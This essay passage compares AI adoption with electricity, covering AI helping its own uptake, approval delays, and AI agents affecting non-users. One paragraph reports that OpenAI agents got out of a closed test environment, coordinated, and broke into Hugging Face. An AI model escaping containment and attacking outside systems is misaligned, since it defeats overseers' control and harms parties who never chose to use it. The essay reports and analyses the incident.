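Instant updates make effects arrive sooner, but not necessarily in larger jumps. Someone who replaces a dishwasher after ten years gets a decade of improvements at once, whereas a chatbot's users get improvements in small steps. The effects would come in a large jump if a company held back a major improvement and then released it to everyone at the same time.

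AI can also help people adopt AI. A coding agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, and a chatbot can teach people how to use it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. This difference weakens the comparison with electricity and should shorten the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

It will shorten some delays much more than others. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to connect a new system to its records and another 18 to get it approved. If AI cuts the first job to one month, the whole process still takes 19 months, a little over half the original time. The more of the delay that comes from approval, liability or trust, the less AI's help is worth. Christiano expects the time needed to put AI to use to shrink gradually as the systems improve, which would make uptake faster without making it jump. (Help with adoption is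 also different from AI improving AI, which could raise capability without adding a single user.)

The third difference, and the most important for sudden effects, is that an AI agent may affect people who never chose to use it. The journalist Derek Thompson raised the wider problem in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), which asks whether AI is normal. He accepted that its effects on jobs had been slow so far, but he was much more worried about its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. In a May 2026 follow-up to their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed with him about how governments should respond, but agreed that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. They apply their argument about slow adoption to the labour market, and base their argument about misuse on whether a capability helps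 attackers or defenders more.

AI agents may break into systems without a human attacker directing them. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, describes them as coordinating with each other and looking online for help with the test. His guest Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, thinks the danger of AI causing human extinction is about as worrying as the chance of aliens landing tomorrow. The incident is still an example of AI affecting a company that had no part in the test.

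The older technologies had to be adopted before they could have an effect. Pearl Street could not light a house without wires, and a Picturephone did nothing for someone who didn't have one. Where an AI agent can act without being adopted, slow uptake gives no protection. Defences, however, still have to spread through adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, so that many separate protections limit the damage from an attack, and they blame slow policymaking for how little has been done. The delays that hold back AI's benefits can therefore also hold back protection against its misuse.
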